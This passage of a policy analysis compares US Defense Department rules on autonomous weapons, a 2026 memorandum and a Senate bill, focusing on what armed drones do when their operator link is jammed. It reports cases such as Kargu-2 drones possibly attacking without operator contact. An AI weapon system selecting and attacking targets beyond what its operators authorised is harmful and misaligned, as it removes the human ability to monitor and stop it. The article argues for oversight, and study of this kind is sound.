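| Interface | Understandable to trained operators, with "traceable" feedback | Adds an example about showing which actions belong to the operator and which to the system; feedback must be "transparent" |
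| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks; a general class or a particular model does not qualify |
| Unintended engagement | Force that results in damage to people or objects nobody intended to target | Force against such people or objects, even if it causes no damage |

Other provisions limit the effect of this apparent relaxation of Pentagon policy. A semi-autonomous weapon is defined as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected, so a drone that searches for new targets when its link fails also has an autonomous mode. The 2023 text requires senior officials to approve a weapon with both kinds of mode before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon may have considered the old sentence redundant, but the directive doesn't explain why it was left out.

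The 2012 rule also allowed exceptions. Senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside it. Both versions let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Still, the two approaches differ when something fails. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend, while the 2012 rule required the design to meet a condition under a particular fault. For example, a drone's software might switch from the selected truck to a similar one after the link fails. Because nobody intended the drone to select its own target, it might keep its semi-autonomous label and avoid the senior review. Under the 2012 text, its developers would have had to show specifically that it would not switch targets with the link down.

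General duties in the 2023 text could cover the same case. The text lists degraded communications as a cause of failure, and it requires developers to minimize failures and test the weapon against realistic countermeasures. But a general duty is easier to overlook than a sentence about lost links, and a tester checking compliance would have to infer that this case needs testing. Restoring the sentence would add little burden, because any weapon that already meets the definition should be able to satisfy it.

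Neither version stops a drone from finishing an attack on the target its operator selected. The 2012 rule applied only to targets that nobody had selected, so onboard guidance of the kind in early Switchblade 600s was compatible with it. The rule didn't protect someone who walked up to the original target after the link failed.

The old rule also depended on the phrase "specific target groups", which the 2012 directive left undefined. An official could have read "enemy tanks in this valley" as a group that an operator had selected, and a drone without a link could then have attacked any tank there. The definition added in 2023 partly closes that gap by excluding a general class or a particular model, but it doesn't specify what happens if a group scatters. According to Just Security, it is also uncertain how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if a swarm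 then attacked unlawfully.

The 2023 text exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, which creates another difficulty when links are lost. One exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones from attack, provided they aim only at equipment. "Supervised" means that operators can intervene and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. If the weapon is on the drone and the link goes down, nobody can intervene. On the most cautious reading, such a weapon should stop firing when it loses contact with its operators, but the directive doesn't state this explicitly.

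### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum contains no instruction on lost links.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. An update could exist without being public. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, and the military approved new targeting principles in April without announcing them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Until a new text is available, nobody outside the government can say how the update treats a drone that loses contact with its operator.

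The memorandum requires all artificial intelligence that the national security agencies adopt to be robust and controllable, but its definitions of these terms favor different responses to jamming. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions, and controllability as people's ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone that continues its attack through jamming is more robust, but its operator can neither monitor nor correct it while the link is down. Breaking off prevents an uncontrolled attack but sacrifices the mission. The new directive will need to specify which requirement takes precedence, or for which weapons each one does.

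Congress might set some of these rules first. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would require operator supervision, ways to stop an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how a system selected its targets. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

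Manual control is a poor fail-safe for a lost link, because the operator needs that link to take over the aircraft. If the bill became law in this form, a developer could meet the requirement with a manual control that stops working when the link is jammed. The requirement would be more useful if it also covered the period after the link fails.

The proposed repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses has stronger support. Crews caught the stale route through terrain and the misplaced fuel switch on the Altair before either caused a crash, and researchers learned of them largely through interviews and informants. The records of target selection would help too, because a station could at least preserve the image in which the operator chose the target, even if the drone's memory did not survive the impact.

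Someone also has to check compliance with the rules. According to Liang, the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut DOT&E, the testing office that found the faults in the Fire Scout's controls, by two-thirds. But the Senate bill would make that office responsible for confirming that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

An October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a small sample of how the Pentagon follows softer guidance. The office surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different project using artificial intelligence (AI). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,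 report shows* (2026). The Pentagon had filled three of ten authorized positions in the division that helps with education on the tenets.

These answers are weak evidence about armed drones. The ten projects are a small share of the Pentagon's more than 300, some were at an early stage, and they included tools for processing surveillance as well as weapons. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding in the way the directive is. But the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because a lost-link fault may show up only after enemies start to jam the weapon in service.

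### What an armed drone should do without its operator

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, argued for human control in a 2016 report on the operational risks of autonomous weapons. He stressed that a person can act as a fail-safe when a machine is in a situation its designers didn't expect. Without that person, a flawed weapon may keep failing in the same way.

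When many drones can repeat the same error, the worst days can be much worse even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose 50 operators each direct one drone a day, and each has a 2 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. They will average one such mistake a day, and a day with ten or more is almost impossible. Now suppose 50 drones choose their own targets with identical software, and on one day in 50 the conditions trigger a flaw that makes them all attack the wrong target. The average is still one mistaken attack a day, but the mistakes happen 50 at a time. An operator who could stop the drones after the third attack would prevent the other 47.

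On this view, a drone that loses its link has lost its fail-safe, so it should do less. It might finish an attack already under way, within narrow limits, but it shouldn't start a new one.

An operator is a fail-safe only with good information and enough time. The Watchkeeper crew had a working link but destroyed a drone that was flying itself to safety. An operator looking at false video or a spoofed map might approve a wrong attack as readily as a machine would choose one. These are fair reasons not to treat human approval as proof of safety. They don't show that removing the operator would help, because the drone often relies on the same false data. Operators also differ in what they notice, unlike identical programs.

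Supporters of greater autonomy argue that armies at war have no choice but to allow it. If every drone must break off its attack when its link fails, an enemy with a jammer can protect a depot against any number of drones. Just Security describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can operate where radio control is impossible and reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. An army that refuses to use such drones may lose more of its own soldiers. The new American targeting doctrine also raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems, although the passage NDTV quotes refers to the speed of war and adversaries' progress, not to jamming. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

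This argument is strong when an operator has already selected the target, but weaker when the drone searches for new ones. An enemy who jams the datalink may also spoof navigation and put out decoys, so the drone would be choosing targets when its information was least reliable. Onboard guidance already saves many attacks that jamming would have spoiled, and fiber-optic control avoids datalink jamming altogether. Anyone arguing for a drone that searches for targets without an operator needs to show what it adds to these methods and whether the extra successes justify the extra mistakes.

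It can also be hard to establish afterward whether an operator or the drone chose a target, because an observer on the ground would see the same strike either way. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this. The attacks could fit the 2012 rule if the operators selected the targets before losing contact, but would break it if the drones selected them.

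Design can determine whether a weapon attacks after losing its link more firmly than policy can. Some weapons that could attack by themselves wait for an operator's consent, as the Altius reportedly does. If the software needs a consent message before each attack, a dead link stops the weapon from starting a new one. If consent is only a procedure the crew follows, the crew can't apply it once the link is lost, and the weapon could still attack. A review that checks only how a service intends to use a weapon could miss this difference.

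Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, traces military accidents to how armed forces develop their software. Developers fix the requirements early, and operators get few chances to report problems before the system is in use. If he is right, a debate about what the drone should do in its last minute without a link comes too late, and the better remedy is for operators to use early versions under jamming and deliberate outages, and for developers to change the software in response.

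Several accidents fit this account. Crews at Nogales had logged 16 console lockups before the crash, but nobody had fixed the problem. The planning software that gave a Global Hawk a taxi speed of 155 knots worked as designed, but its developers had not foreseen the situation on the ground. Early trials with crews might have exposed both problems.

Better development can't replace a rule for lost links, though. Developers still have to program some response, and operators may disagree about it because the crew launching an attack and the troops beneath its path face different risks. Ding's evidence is also limited because it comes from past accidents, where poor development is easy to find once someone looks for it. Careful comparisons with systems that were built the same way but never failed would make the explanation more convincing.

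Frequent software updates create another interface problem. A crew trained on a drone that returns home when jammed may receive a new version that continues to the target. Unless the station displays the change and someone retrains the crew, they will launch it expecting it to return home if jammed.
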